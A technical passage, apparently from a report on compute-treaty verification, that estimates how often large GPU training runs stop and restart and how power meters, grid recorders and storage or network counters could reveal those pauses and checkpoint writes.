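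Epoch AI describes 50,000 hours as the failure interval of a single H100, which is slightly misleading because the figure counts all 419 unexpected stops, including those caused by software bugs and network faults. Counting only the 268 stops that Meta blamed on GPUs gives about 79,000 hours.

Other components follow the same law. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that, even if the links between servers' network cards and the switches each lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour.

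In a period of *t* hours, the expected number of stops is *Nt*/*H*, and the chance of seeing none is

P(no stop) = e^(−*Nt*/*H*).

The number of stops depends only on *Nt*, the total GPU-hours, and grows with it. An operator who spreads the same computation over fewer GPUs and a longer period should see the same number of stops, but further apart.

The run of 10²⁴ FLOP described earlier, 28 hours on 10,000 GPUs, uses 280,000 GPU-hours. At Llama 3's failure rate, it would stop between five and six times on average, with a 0.4% chance of not stopping at all. Finishing in 28 hours depends on very efficient computation, though. At the speed Meta reports for Llama 3, about 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the same run would need 694,000 GPU-hours and stop about 14 times. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop between 560 and 1,400 times, depending on efficiency. But a run of 10²² FLOP, which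 takes 16 GPUs a week, would most likely finish without stopping, so restarts can't help a verifier enforce the draft treaty's lowest threshold.

A verifier who doesn't know the site's failure rate can use the range from the table. A run on 16,384 GPUs of an established type should stop between 20 and 100 times a week. A run on 2,048 of them should stop roughly 3 to 13 times, and at the most reliable operator's rate it has about an 8% chance of going a week without stopping.

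### Testing the constant-rate assumption

The proportional scaling has good support. Kokolis and colleagues fitted one failure rate to each cluster and compared its predictions with jobs of different sizes. On RSC-1, the predictions matched the observed times to failure for jobs of 4 to 512 servers. Smaller jobs were less predictable, mostly because experimental use caused groups of related failures.

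The text of their paper puts the mean time to failure of 1,024-GPU jobs at 7.9 hours, but the fitted rate for RSC-1 predicts about 29. The 7.9-hour figure is also shorter than the around 10 hours given for jobs with four times as many GPUs, which should fail sooner. The fitted rate agrees better with the rest of the data, so it is safer to use.

It also seems reasonable to assume that machines fail independently at any given moment. ByteDance found that failures typically hit one machine and rarely several at once, so it keeps only four spares for a job with 1,024 machines.

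A constant failure rate is much harder to defend. The 30-day average on RSC-1 ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. The large jobs behind that average should produce roughly 200 failures in a month, and chance alone would shift that count by about 7%, so the swings were too large to be explained by chance. A driver bug was the dominant cause of failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links pushed up the rate in the summer of 2024. New health checks also raised the apparent rate because they detected faults that had previously gone uncounted.

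Monthly variation in the failure rate matters when the record is short. At the long-term average rate on RSC-1, a run using 2,048 GPUs has a 19% chance of going a day without a failure. That chance was 53% in the best month and 1% in the worst.

Failures also cluster after a restart. On Microsoft's new accelerators, many jobs failed in their first 5 to 20 minutes, often while still loading data or a checkpoint, because some machines were already faulty. Lablup's report lists how long each of ten sessions had run when a GPU failed. The average was 49 hours. A constant failure rate would put fewer than one of the ten failures in the first two hours on average, but three occurred then, two of them on the same server on the same day. Ten cases are weak evidence, but 3 of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times that operators excluded a machine from a job, which also suggests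 that a few faulty machines cause many of the failures.

Some engineers therefore don't assume a constant failure rate. *SPARe* (2026) models failures with a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter lets the rate change with time. A value below one makes failures most likely soon after a start, and a value of one gives a constant rate. For a system of 600,000 H100s, *SPARe* projects a failure every 5 minutes on average, the same as Epoch AI's rate gives, but the two models space the failures differently. If failures bunch together, a short record is more likely to contain none, and also more likely to contain several in a row.

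Engineers also restart runs deliberately, and failure rates don't predict those restarts. ByteDance describes a job on 1,000 GPUs that restarted 27 times in ten days, for reasons that included infrastructure faults and changes to the training method. At Llama 3's failure rate, such a job would have about five unexpected stops. ByteDance now holds non-urgent changes until the next failure, or for 24 hours by default if none occurs. This combines many planned restarts with unplanned ones, so the total is closer to the number of failures.

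### From the fault to full speed

How long the other GPUs wait after a machine breaks depends on whether the fault produces an error message. If it does, ByteDance usually detects the fault in about a minute, and regular inspections cut this to 10 seconds for a lost GPU and 2 seconds for a crashed operating system. If it doesn't, the job can sit idle until the communication software times out, which takes 10 minutes with one common default and 30 or 60 minutes with others.

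The operator then has to find the faulty machine. ByteDance says this takes 2 to 15 minutes for faults with clear symptoms, but engineers once spent over an hour and a half tracing a hang by hand. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that, once it has the data, takes under 5 seconds to work out which GPUs the others are waiting for. They injected about 1,500 faults into test jobs, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

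Next the system shuts down the remaining processes and brings in a replacement. At Meta, returning all the GPUs and requesting a new set could take up to five minutes. ByteDance needed nearly 13 minutes to requeue a whole job on 16,384 GPUs. Both companies now keep spare machines ready. In ByteDance's tests, this made restarting after removing a machine up to 11 times faster.

The GPUs must then reconnect, reload the model and run a first step, which is slower than usual because the software must compile code and fetch the first batches of data. Meta timed these stages only once at each of several sizes because repeating the trials on so many GPUs would have been too expensive. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 with 98,000. The first step took about 200 seconds at the largest size, compared with 20 for a normal step. The whole recovery took up to 10 minutes, so finding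 a replacement, starting the software and loading the checkpoint probably took around three minutes in total.

The time needed to read a checkpoint varies widely with the storage system. Epoch AI estimates about 5 minutes for Llama 3, assuming that many GPUs read overlapping copies of the same data. Lablup measured an average of 33 minutes over 20 session starts, but that includes loading training data. Loading alone took longer at that site than a complete restart did at Meta.

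| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | 2–60 s | 10–60 min |
| Finding the faulty machine | Under 5 s | Over 90 min |
| Replacing it and relaunching the job | About 1 min | 5–13 min |
| Reconnecting the GPUs | 17 s | 200 s |
| Reading checkpoint and data | A few minutes | 33 min |
| First step | Near the normal 20 s | 200 s |

The slow cases are unlikely to coincide, and most restarts on well-run clusters are short. Meta loses 3% to 5% of its time on the 32,000-GPU job, or 5 to 8 minutes per stop, including repeated work. Microsoft's average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours in March 2025, when operators did everything by hand, to under 10 minutes in July, when software handled almost every case.

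Some stops last much longer than the average, however. Once ByteDance has located a fault, it restarts in 93 seconds on average after a GPU software error but takes 71 minutes when the training produces invalid numbers, because the faulty chip gives no other sign. Its three-month run had about 97% effective training time, so it lost some 65 hours to 175 incidents, an average of 22 minutes each. A few long investigations must account for much of the lost time.

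A restart can also fail. *From Detection to Recovery* describes 12 chains of automatic retries, totaling 73 attempts. Only four of the chains ended in a working job. The gap between attempts had a median of 11 minutes and varied very little. Loading took about half an hour, so most failed attempts probably ended before it finished. An outside observer might see the site start up and collapse every 11 minutes for an hour or more, a more regular pattern than a single restart.

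At 100,000 GPUs, restarting all of them becomes impractical. Recovery takes 10 of every 18 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training, before counting repeated steps. Salpekar and colleagues therefore designed a system in which most of the GPUs keep training while one group restarts, which would also make the outage harder to see.

### Stalls without a restart

Some stalls never lead to a reload. Network cards and switches can drop out briefly and recover by themselves, and ByteDance's monitoring system removes a machine for a network fault only after repeated alerts. Every GPU may wait until the network recovers, but the job then continues from where it was.

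In a hang, which is more serious, one GPU stops responding without reporting an error, and the others wait for a message that never arrives. Meta found that a failed link between GPUs in the same server often causes a hang. ByteDance recorded 5,506 hung jobs in three months, about a tenth of all its incidents. Its largest jobs hung 26 times in one month, 21 times because of infrastructure and five because of users' code. The GPU that reports a problem may not be the source of it. Kokolis and colleagues note that a healthy GPU can report a communication time-out because another is still stuck loading data.

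Most hangs end in a restart, but the stall before it can last far longer than the restart. On a site that relies on default time-outs, long stalls should cluster around 10, 30 or 60 minutes. A verifier could use this pattern, although nobody seems to have looked for it from outside. Such long waits must have been rare on Llama 3's run, because the average time lost stayed below 17 minutes.

Slow processors, known as stragglers, are more common than hangs and harder to notice. A GPU that takes 20% longer to compute leaves all the others idle for about a sixth of each computing phase. The job keeps running without a pause that could be counted, but its cadence slows and its average power draw falls somewhat.

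Lablup's report cites two surveys of how often stragglers occur. Wu and colleagues found stragglers with failing or degraded hardware in 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs, which finished about 35% late on average. Lin and colleagues found that stragglers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours, which they blamed mostly on uneven workloads and software housekeeping. Microsoft also had housekeeping delays on its cluster, where each process cleared unused memory at a different moment and held up all the rest, until engineers made the processes do it at fixed intervals.

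These slowdowns can last much longer than a restart. *MCCL* cites an average of 72 minutes for those caused by network congestion, and hardware faults can last even longer. In the worst case tested in *Malleus* (2024), stragglers raised the step time of a 110-billion-parameter model from 19.2 to 106.1 seconds. Llama 3's training speed varied by only 1% to 2% over the day, because GPUs slowed down in the midday heat. A verifier who expects a fixed step time could therefore lose track of a run that has only slowed down.

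## Measuring pauses in a facility's power draw

When the processors of a synchronous run stall together, the site's power draw falls. Whether a verifier can see the drop depends on how much of the metered load comes from the run and how often the meter takes a reading.

### From one processor to the whole site

An Nvidia H100 has a power limit of 700 W and draws about 100 W when idle, a difference of 600 W. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives the fall in grid load as 667 W per GPU, because the power supplies lose about a tenth of what they take in. For 100,000 GPUs, the fall is 66.7 MW. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that every GPU goes from its limit to idle.

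The drop is a smaller share of the load the farther the meter is from the GPUs, because other equipment keeps running. An H100 that goes from 700 W to 100 W cuts its power by 86%. In the Meta racks described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), GPUs typically use more than 70% of the power. If nothing else in such a rack slowed down, an 86% drop in GPU power would cut the rack's load by about 60%. Servers use 60% to 90% of a data center's electricity, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026). The drop at the main meter would then be 36% to 54%, even if the run used every server.

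These figures come from different hardware, so the result is only a rough guide. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on a system for smoothing rack power, reports a larger drop, 80%, for a whole rack. The calculations below use 60%.

At a serving site, pauses mostly average out. If 1,000 independent groups each pause 1% of the time, about ten are pausing at any moment, give or take three.

Meta has also recorded how a slowdown in one machine affects the power draw of the rest of a training job. Ardestani and colleagues changed the power limit on one host and plotted the combined power of all the others. When the limited host slowed down, the others also drew less power, as expected with a straggler.

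### What engineers have recorded

Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports that power across the data center can change by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs wait for a checkpoint or a data exchange. Later papers on data center power repeat this claim, but the Llama 3 paper doesn't support it with a power trace or a description of the meter. At 667 W each, the 16,384 GPUs of Llama 3's largest run would account for about 11 MW, so "tens of megawatts" is probably a loose order of magnitude or refers to a larger group of GPUs.

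Choukse and colleagues published power readings from a large production job on racks of Nvidia's DGX-H100 servers. They report that GPU power can fall close to idle while the GPUs synchronize or work on a checkpoint. Most of the variation in their trace lies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, the frequency of training steps. Checkpoints half an hour apart repeat at about 0.0006 cycles per second and would not stand out in that analysis.

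The clearest example of a fault is in a Stanford paper, *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), which shows the power of a 40 MW cluster during a training job on H100s. The load ramps up at the start, dips periodically as the GPUs communicate, and collapses when a fault strikes about 400 seconds into the trace. It falls at up to 193.7 MW per second, fast enough to take the cluster from full power to zero in about 0.2 seconds. The paper describes the trace as "derived from" a training job, so it is unclear whether a meter recorded all 40 MW or the researchers scaled up a smaller recording.

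Another measurement comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid. Liu and colleagues cite its figures for a 50 MW block of a 200 MW AI training site. The block's fastest ramp was 1.9 times its rated load per second, over about 250 milliseconds. If the ramp held that rate, the load changed by about 24 MW, nearly half the block's rated load. Liu and colleagues use the example to illustrate checkpoints, but a ramp rate alone isn't enough to identify what caused the change.

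Such speeds are close to the physical limit. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, notes that a server's power supply holds its input current steady for one or two cycles of the mains. A facility therefore needs roughly 50 milliseconds to change its load, although a GPU can change its own in microseconds. Jensen and colleagues list start-up, shutdown, communication, checkpoints and job failure as causes of ramps between peak and idle power, so a verifier can't identify the cause from the speed of the fall. How long the power stays low and how it changes afterward should be more informative.

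Only one of these measurements is tied to a specific checkpoint, and its source is hard to trace. Ma and colleagues report that power fell from about 0.45 MW to below 0.3 MW on 2,336 A100 GPUs, and they credit the figure to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024). That paper covers two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, but they have 2,288 and 2,416 GPUs, and neither number matches. The measurement may have covered 292 eight-GPU servers in the larger cluster, which would total 2,336 GPUs, but this is a guess.

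The power level is also surprisingly low. Even if the GPUs used all of the 0.45 MW, they would average 193 W each, under half of an A100's 400 W limit. Hu and colleagues found that GPUs account for only about two-thirds of the power in their servers, so the true average would be even lower. Some of the GPUs were probably idle or doing other work, which would also explain why the checkpoint removed only about a third of the load. Hu and colleagues logged power every 15 seconds and published their traces, so other researchers may be able to check the figure. Until someone does, it is second-hand evidence that a blocking checkpoint can be visible across a cluster.

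Meta's 150 MW site, with 83,000 GB200 GPUs in five buildings, would be a good place to look for these events. Ardestani and colleagues include a trace from a training cluster spanning the region, but they use it to illustrate software that fills the gaps between steps with pointless arithmetic. The pulses from training disappeared when this software was on. The paper includes no trace of a checkpoint or a fault.

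An electric utility has detected a computing pattern in measurements from its grid. Dominion, the utility in northern Virginia, collected about a year of synchrophasor data, which are precisely timed measurements of voltage and current. Its engineers noticed power swings after outages and at first suspected a stability problem. According to Cheerla, the cause was a data center load that cycled about 0.4 times a second. This cycling was the rhythm of a workload, not a checkpoint or restart.

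There is very little public field evidence of the slower changes in power draw that checkpoints and training failures cause. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centers and other large computing loads behave on the grid and cataloged 19 field observations. Most concern how sites reacted to faults on the power lines, and none describes a checkpoint or a failure in a training run.

Researchers often fill this gap with assumed profiles, which a reader can easily mistake for measurements. Ma and colleagues simulate pauses that cut power by 1 to 3 MW, with two-second ramps at either end. Liu and colleagues also model their checkpoint profiles. Krajacic and colleagues show traces that they call real-world but don't name a site, and their main analysis replaces the traces with a square wave between 50% and 100% of the rated load. *EasyRider* uses a load that falls from 35 MW to 7 MW as a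 worked example. These profiles can't be used to confirm how deep a real checkpoint dip is or how long it lasts.

### How often a meter must take readings

Most meters report an average over some period. If a pause lasts *d* seconds, cuts the metered load by a fraction *f* and falls entirely within an averaging period of *W* seconds, the reading changes by

*f* × *d*/*W*.

With a drop of 60%, a 3-second pause changes a 15-minute average by 0.6 × 3/900, or 0.2%. The same calculation for other pauses and meters gives:

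| Pause | 15-minute average | 1-minute average | 1-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, a fast asynchronous save | 0.03% | 0.5% | 30% |
| 3 s, a short stall | 0.2% | 3% | 60% |
| 30 s, a blocking save | 2% | 30% | 60% |
| 10 min, a restart | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The table gives the best case for detecting each pause. A 10-minute restart that falls evenly across two 15-minute periods lowers both readings by 20% instead of lowering one by 40%. Other work on the site makes the percentage change smaller still. A run on 16,384 of Meta's 83,000 GPUs would occupy about a fifth of the site, so the restart would change a 15-minute reading by at most 8%, and the 30-second save would change it by at most 0.4%.

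Changes in cooling and in other jobs could easily hide a change of 0.4%. Meta's planners set aside 300 kW of every 3 MW for cooling, but found that actual use varied with the weather and sometimes exceeded the plan. A 15-minute meter is therefore useful mainly for detecting restarts, and only when one run dominates the site. A verifier needs readings about every second to see stalls of a few seconds. Even faster readings would not distinguish a half-second save from the ordinary dips between training steps.

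Some systems take brief readings with gaps between them instead of averaging continuously. Each rack power supply in Meta's cluster calculates a running one-second average, and the monitoring system collects a value every few seconds. With a three-second interval, the readings cover only one second in three. A half-second stall then has a 50% chance of overlapping a reading, while a stall of two seconds or more always overlaps at least one.

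Longer gaps between readings create false pauses as well as missed ones. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) uses records from a production computing center that logs the power of 74 rack units every 30 seconds. If such readings were instantaneous and a training run spent a fifth of each step at low power, one reading in five would be low even if the run never paused. Three low readings in a row would occur by chance about 18 times a day, and six in a row about once a week. A verifier could recognize a 10-minute restart from its twenty low readings but couldn't trust one or two low readings as evidence of a pause. Meters that average over the full 30 seconds avoid this problem because each reading covers many steps.

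The way an operator summarizes power data can also hide pauses. Meta found that its rack power supplies overstate the true load, and that the 70th percentile of each minute's readings agreed best with more accurate sensors. That statistic works for managing power limits, but a pause has to fill 70% of a minute to pull it down to the low level. If an operator kept only this statistic, a pause of up to about 40 seconds within one minute would barely change the record. A verifier should therefore ask for the original readings, or at least for minimums and averages.

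### Who holds the records

Power passes through several meters on its way to the GPUs, and different parties own them. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned and actual use over 5- to 15-minute intervals. A verifier could get these readings without relying on the operator, but they are too coarse to show anything except long outages.

The operator's own sensors are much faster. At Meta's site, electricity flows from main switchboards through smaller ones to power panels, each feeding a group of racks. Meta's monitoring system reads critical equipment as often as every three seconds, usually with a delay of less than a second. A data center that manages its power limits closely probably has records that show most pauses longer than a few seconds.

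Switchboard data could also show how far a pause spreads, which a single meter for the whole site cannot. Meta's five buildings have four data halls each and three main switchboards per hall, or 60 switchboards in total, each feeding about 1,400 GPUs on average. A run on 16,384 GPUs would need about twelve switchboards, and a stall should lower the load on all of them within the same few seconds. Independent serving groups would not normally pause together, although a shared network or power problem could affect them all. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison as a test for training.

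An operator hiding a training run could alter these records, so a verifier may need its own sealed meter. Kimpson and colleagues suggest clamping one around an input cable. They expect such meters to sit at the rack or the facility's input and take about ten readings a second, which is more than enough to detect checkpoints and restarts. Their simulations assume that the equipment between the GPUs and the meter passes changes in power through unaltered. Detecting longer pauses depends less on this assumption, because a power supply that smooths out a one-second rhythm would barely change how a 10-minute outage appears in the readings.

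Grid recorders are faster still. Synchrophasor units usually report 30 or 60 times a second, which gives 15 or 30 readings during a half-second stall, although Cheerla warns that this is too slow for some of the electrical oscillations that worry grid engineers. Fault recorders sample even faster, but many save data only when an electrical disturbance triggers them, and a routine checkpoint may not trigger them.

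| Record | Usual holder | Readings | Pauses it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's scheduling or billing data | Utility | Every 5–15 minutes | Long restarts |
| Rack log in a production center | Operator | Every 30 seconds | Restarts and some long saves |
| Meta's panels and switchboards | Operator | Up to every 3 seconds | Most pauses longer than a few seconds |
| Verifier's clamp-on meter | Verifier | About 10 a second | Nearly all, if the run is a large share of the load |
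| Synchrophasor unit | Utility or grid operator | 30 or 60 a second | Nearly all, if the run is a large share of the load |

The last column is inferred from the reading rates rather than tested. Cheerla points out that a cut in computing and a switch to backup power can look the same in readings from a meter at the grid connection. To tell them apart, a verifier would need a sensor inside the facility or the backup system's log.

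### What grid rules require

Grid operators have begun to regulate large computing loads, mainly because sites can disconnect suddenly when the voltage dips. The rules may create records that a verifier could use, but they aren't designed to identify what a data center is computing.

NERC has issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious notice, on these loads. The alert sets a minimum standard for the computer models that planners use to predict how a site will respond to a disturbance. The models' settings come from equipment makers and a questionnaire for data center operators. According to Cheerla's comparison of such rules, the alert doesn't specify any check of the models against field measurements, so it can't be relied on to produce a continuous power record.

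A NERC technical reference describes how engineers may compare a model with monitored data while a new site is coming into service. It also notes that 120 or 240 readings a second would capture fast oscillations more accurately than 30 or 60. On October 26, 2026, NERC's board adopted its first reliability standards for computing loads, including one on interconnection, studies and modeling data. NERC still has to file the standards with the federal energy regulator, and they are not yet enforceable.

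Some local rules depend more directly on measurement. Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, caps oscillations in a site's power at 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz and at 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz. Checking the upper end of that range requires more than 110 readings a second, easily enough to capture a stall. The cap applies to much faster oscillations than half-hourly checkpoints, so a site could meet it and still show deep dips in power when it saves. Southern Company also monitors the performance of new sites, and continues to do so after they enter service.

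The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, also plans to require higher-resolution recorders. EirGrid, the Irish grid operator, has by contrast proposed to assess compliance through studies and has ruled out electrical testing at grid level. Even where a utility has a suitable recorder, a verifier would need permission to see the data and an agreement to keep them long enough. A recorder that saves data only during disturbances could miss months of ordinary checkpoints.

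### Detecting a pause from grid frequency

When a large load disappears, generators briefly produce more power than the grid is using, and the grid's frequency rises. In principle, a verifier could measure this rise from any wall socket on the same grid, without access to the site.

A training stall produces only a weak frequency signal on a large grid. In July 2026, a line fault in Dominion's territory caused data centers to move about 3,800 MW to backup power, and the grid's frequency reached 60.092 Hz (60 is normal). If the frequency started at exactly 60 Hz and the effect is proportional, a stall that removed 40 MW would raise it by about 0.001 Hz. Frequency normally varies by much more than that, and the change would appear across the whole grid, so it wouldn't point to a particular site.

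The frequency of a small isolated grid is far more sensitive to changes in load. Ma and colleagues simulated a data center on its own microgrid and found that a 1.5 MW drop in power draw during a checkpoint shifted the frequency by up to 0.118 Hz. Per megawatt, this is roughly 3,000 times the effect of the 2026 event. A verifier might therefore be able to detect pauses at a large data center with no grid connection from changes in frequency, but would have to measure them on the site's own network.

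Voltage changes are more local. Cheerla cites work in which a wide-area sensor network detected sudden losses of load from their voltage signatures. Such a network might detect the start of a large restart, but following the load's power through the outage and recovery requires more detail than detecting that the load has vanished. A verifier still needs a meter on the site's supply to measure how long a pause lasted.

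## Measuring checkpoint writes in storage and network traffic

A verifier who counts the bytes sent to shared storage could detect asynchronous saves that a power meter misses. The verifier could count them at several places, each requiring a different kind of access.

### Where to count the bytes

Storage servers keep the most detailed records. They log their read and write speeds, how much space is in use and usually which machines are connected. A verifier has to get these logs from the operator or the company that supplies the storage. VAST, Lockwood's employer, collects such data from systems at several cloud providers, so the operator doesn't always hold the only copy.

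A verifier could also monitor the network between the processors and the storage, by tapping the cables or having a switch copy the packet headers. In Kalos, one of the two Shanghai clusters in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, each server has four network cards for training and a fifth for storage, so a tap on the fifth would record only storage traffic. Where both kinds of traffic share a link, their direction may help separate them. Network cards in the other cluster, Seren, sent and received at nearly the same rates, because GPUs exchange data symmetrically. A checkpoint write travels only from servers to storage, so servers should briefly send much more than they receive.

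Switches count the bytes that pass through each port. A verifier needs access to the switches to read these counters, but no special equipment. The counters show how many ports are busy at once, though not where the traffic is going. Because they are cumulative, the difference between two readings includes every byte sent in between. Infrequent readings can blur a burst but will still include it, whereas a power sensor with gaps between its readings can miss it.

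Storage racks draw little power compared with GPUs. Lockwood's 2026 talk, *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, compares two 40.1 PB storage systems. The faster one moves about 2 TB/s and draws 217 kW, and the other is a tenth as fast and draws 26 kW. Even 217 kW is only 2% of the roughly 11 MW that 16,384 GPUs draw, and some of it stays constant whether or not anyone is writing, so the verifier would need a meter on the storage racks themselves. Nobody seems to have published how much their power rises during a save.

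Encryption hides what a checkpoint contains but barely changes its size, so the volume and timing of the traffic remain visible. The number of senders is usually visible too, because switches need addresses to deliver packets. This number is a useful clue because in a distributed checkpoint, as Lockwood explains, each copy of the model writes a different part of the state, so many machines should start sending at about the same time. An operator could hide the number of senders from a tap by sending everything through one encrypted tunnel.

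| Place | Access the verifier needs | What remains visible under encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Storage servers | Logs from the operator or vendor | Volume, timing, reads or writes, space used, usually the senders |
| Links to storage | A tap or copied packet headers | Volume, timing, direction, and the senders unless a tunnel hides them |
| Switch counters | Permission to read the switches | Volume and timing at each port, number of busy ports |
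| Storage rack power | A meter on those racks | Perhaps the timing of large writes |

### What production clusters write and read

The largest public set of measurements comes from VAST's storage servers. For the 2026 talk, Lockwood used a simple algorithm to find training jobs in their records. It detects times when the write rate peaks while the used space grows. Peaks form a group if the gaps between them differ by no more than a factor of 1.5, and groups with similar spacing form a job if every break between them is shorter than a week. The search found 931 jobs on 22 clusters, and Lockwood estimates that the models had 36 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters.

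The median interval between bursts was 10 minutes, compared with 30 and 40 minutes for the individual runs described earlier. Writing took up 10.8% of the interval in the median job, so a typical burst lasted about a minute. The share ranged from 4.8% to 22.2% in the middle half of jobs. These shares are higher than in Lockwood's 2025 study, where writing took up less than 10% of the time in almost all of the 40 runs. The later sample is larger and counts jobs rather than runs, which may explain the difference.

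Write bursts also use less bandwidth than Meta's figures for Llama 3 suggest. In the 2025 study, checkpoints reached shared storage at 50 to 200 GB/s, with no clear relation to model size. At those speeds, a 5.7 TB checkpoint takes between 28 seconds and nearly two minutes to write, whereas Meta's system could write it in about three seconds. A verifier should therefore expect long bursts at low bandwidth on most clusters.

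It is harder to tell how regular the bursts are, because Lockwood's algorithm accepts only peaks with fairly even spacing and so leaves out jobs that saved irregularly. The 931 jobs show that many training runs save at steady intervals, but not what share of all runs do.

Lockwood also tested what determines the checkpoint interval. The best predictor was the cluster a job ran on, which explained 16% of the variation. The size of the model explained about 8% and the number of GPUs in the cluster about 2%, while 63% remained unexplained. Lockwood concludes that users seem to choose their intervals arbitrarily. This makes it less reliable to infer the failure rate or the number of processors from the interval, but an operator's habits may be consistent enough for a verifier to learn them at one site.

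Lockwood lined up 733 job starts on a common time scale, measured in checkpoint intervals. Writes recurred once per interval, while reads came in a single burst at the start, when the machines loaded a checkpoint. Lockwood found no periodic reads of training data, which operators typically copy to the training machines' own disks beforehand. A typical job reached about 40% of its storage system's peak write speed but only 6% of its peak read speed, and 86% of jobs put more load on the system with writes than with reads. SNIA likewise describes checkpointing as large sequential writes from many machines at once, with reads dominating only during recovery.

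The read rate is low because, on a restart, a few machines can read one copy of the checkpoint and pass it to the rest over the training network. A verifier at the storage servers would see one modest burst of reads, and much heavier traffic would follow on the training network.

Testing can change this pattern. Engineers at Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated every checkpoint on about 60 sets of test questions, and at first each test loaded the model separately. If each test loaded only the 16-bit working weights, at 2 bytes per parameter, all 60 would read 120 bytes per parameter, more than eight times the 14 bytes that a full save writes. A burst of writes would then precede a much larger burst of reads, possibly by other machines. The engineers later had each server load the model once and share it among the tests, which cuts the reads sharply. Lockwood's data show no such bursts of reads,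 perhaps because the sample includes only single-user jobs or because those operators test their models elsewhere.

The laboratory's records also include network use. They cover six months of model development but no serving, so they can't show how traffic at a serving site differs.

### How often to read the counter

Suppose that Llama 3's largest run saved to shared storage every 258 seconds, the best interval by the Young-Daly formula if each save wastes three seconds. Each checkpoint is 5.7 TB, so the average rate is

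5,700 GB ÷ 258 s = 22 GB/s.

At Meta's sustained speed of 2 TB/s, however, all of it arrives in about 2.9 seconds, and nothing more arrives for over four minutes. The burst is about ninety times as high as the average. What a verifier sees of it depends on how often the counter produces a reading:

| Time between readings | During a save | Between saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Three or four readings, up to 2,000 GB/s | About 255 readings near zero |
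| 15 seconds | Usually one reading of 380 GB/s | About 16 readings near zero |
| 1 minute | Usually one reading of 95 GB/s | Three or four readings near zero |
| 5 minutes | 19 GB/s, sometimes 38 GB/s | No gap |

The five-minute counter is both coarse and misleading. Its period is longer than the interval between saves, so every reading contains at least one save. About one reading in six contains two, which happens roughly every 31 minutes. The record looks like a steady flow of 19 GB/s with an extra burst every half hour, and a verifier could easily mistake those bursts for half-hourly checkpoints.

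A counter must be read at least twice per checkpoint interval to show separate bursts. Reading it every five minutes is just enough for Lockwood's median job, which saves every 10 minutes, and more than enough for a job that saves every 40. Readings every 15 seconds would be enough for nearly any plausible schedule. One-second readings also show the height and length of each burst, but these mostly reflect the storage system.

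All of these counters give the same daily total. At one save every 258 seconds, the run writes 335 checkpoints a day, or 1.9 PB. That would fill a 40 PB storage system in three weeks, so the operator must delete most old checkpoints. A log of used space should show repeated growth and deletion, which a verifier can compare with the write record.

### Finding one job in a shared record

Several jobs often write to the same storage, and a log of total traffic combines their writes. Engineers have developed ways to separate the traffic by job without help from the jobs' owners, mostly to reduce congestion. Only some of these methods have been tested on AI training.

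Liu, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Identification of Application I/O Signatures from Noisy Server-Side Traces*, introduced a tool, IOSI, for the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Titan's storage system logged its total throughput every two seconds. Liu, in *Server-side Log Data Analytics for I/O Workload Characterization and Coordination*, a doctoral thesis, describes the procedure in detail:

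1. IOSI takes the start and end times of 5 to 10 past runs of the same program from the job scheduler and cuts out the matching parts of the storage log.
2. It discards runs with an unusual length or volume, trims the others to equal length and subtracts the average background traffic.
3. It smooths each record with a wavelet transform, which removes small fluctuations but preserves the timing of the bursts.
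4. It keeps the bursts that occur at about the same time, with about the same shape, in nearly all the runs.

The tests used S3D, a simulation of burning gases, and three artificial programs that wrote at fixed intervals. IOSI recovered all 25 bursts from the artificial programs and missed one of S3D's. The patterns it produced had cross-correlations of 0.72 to 0.95 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

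A verifier would struggle to use IOSI directly. IOSI needs honest start and end times, which an operator hiding a run won't provide. It also needs several runs of the same program, but an operator may train a large model only once. Liu suggests that parts of a long run could suffice because its writes repeat. A verifier might treat the stretches between restarts as separate runs, but this is untested. The thesis also presents a successor, AID, which finds the programs that write heavily without being given a list of them, but still needs the scheduler's log.

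*Capturing Periodic I/O Using Frequency Techniques* (Tarraf, Bandet and colleagues, 2023) describes FTIO, a method that looks for periodic writing in a single record. FTIO uses a Fourier transform to split the write rate into frequencies, then scores each frequency by how many standard deviations its power lies above the average across all frequencies. A frequency becomes a candidate if its score is at least 3 and at least 80% of the highest score. FTIO reports a period if there are one or two candidates, and otherwise usually reports that the writing isn't periodic. It can also check the result by comparing the record with time-shifted copies of itself.

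Software inside the job recorded the writes in these tests, but Tarraf and colleagues note that logs from the storage system could be used instead. They ran FTIO on benchmarks and scientific programs, none of which trained AI models. For LAMMPS, a program that simulates atoms and molecules, FTIO found a period of 25.7 seconds, while the true average was 27.4 seconds. The error stayed below 1% on artificial records with evenly spaced bursts. The average error rose to as much as 11% when the processes wrote out of step with each other.

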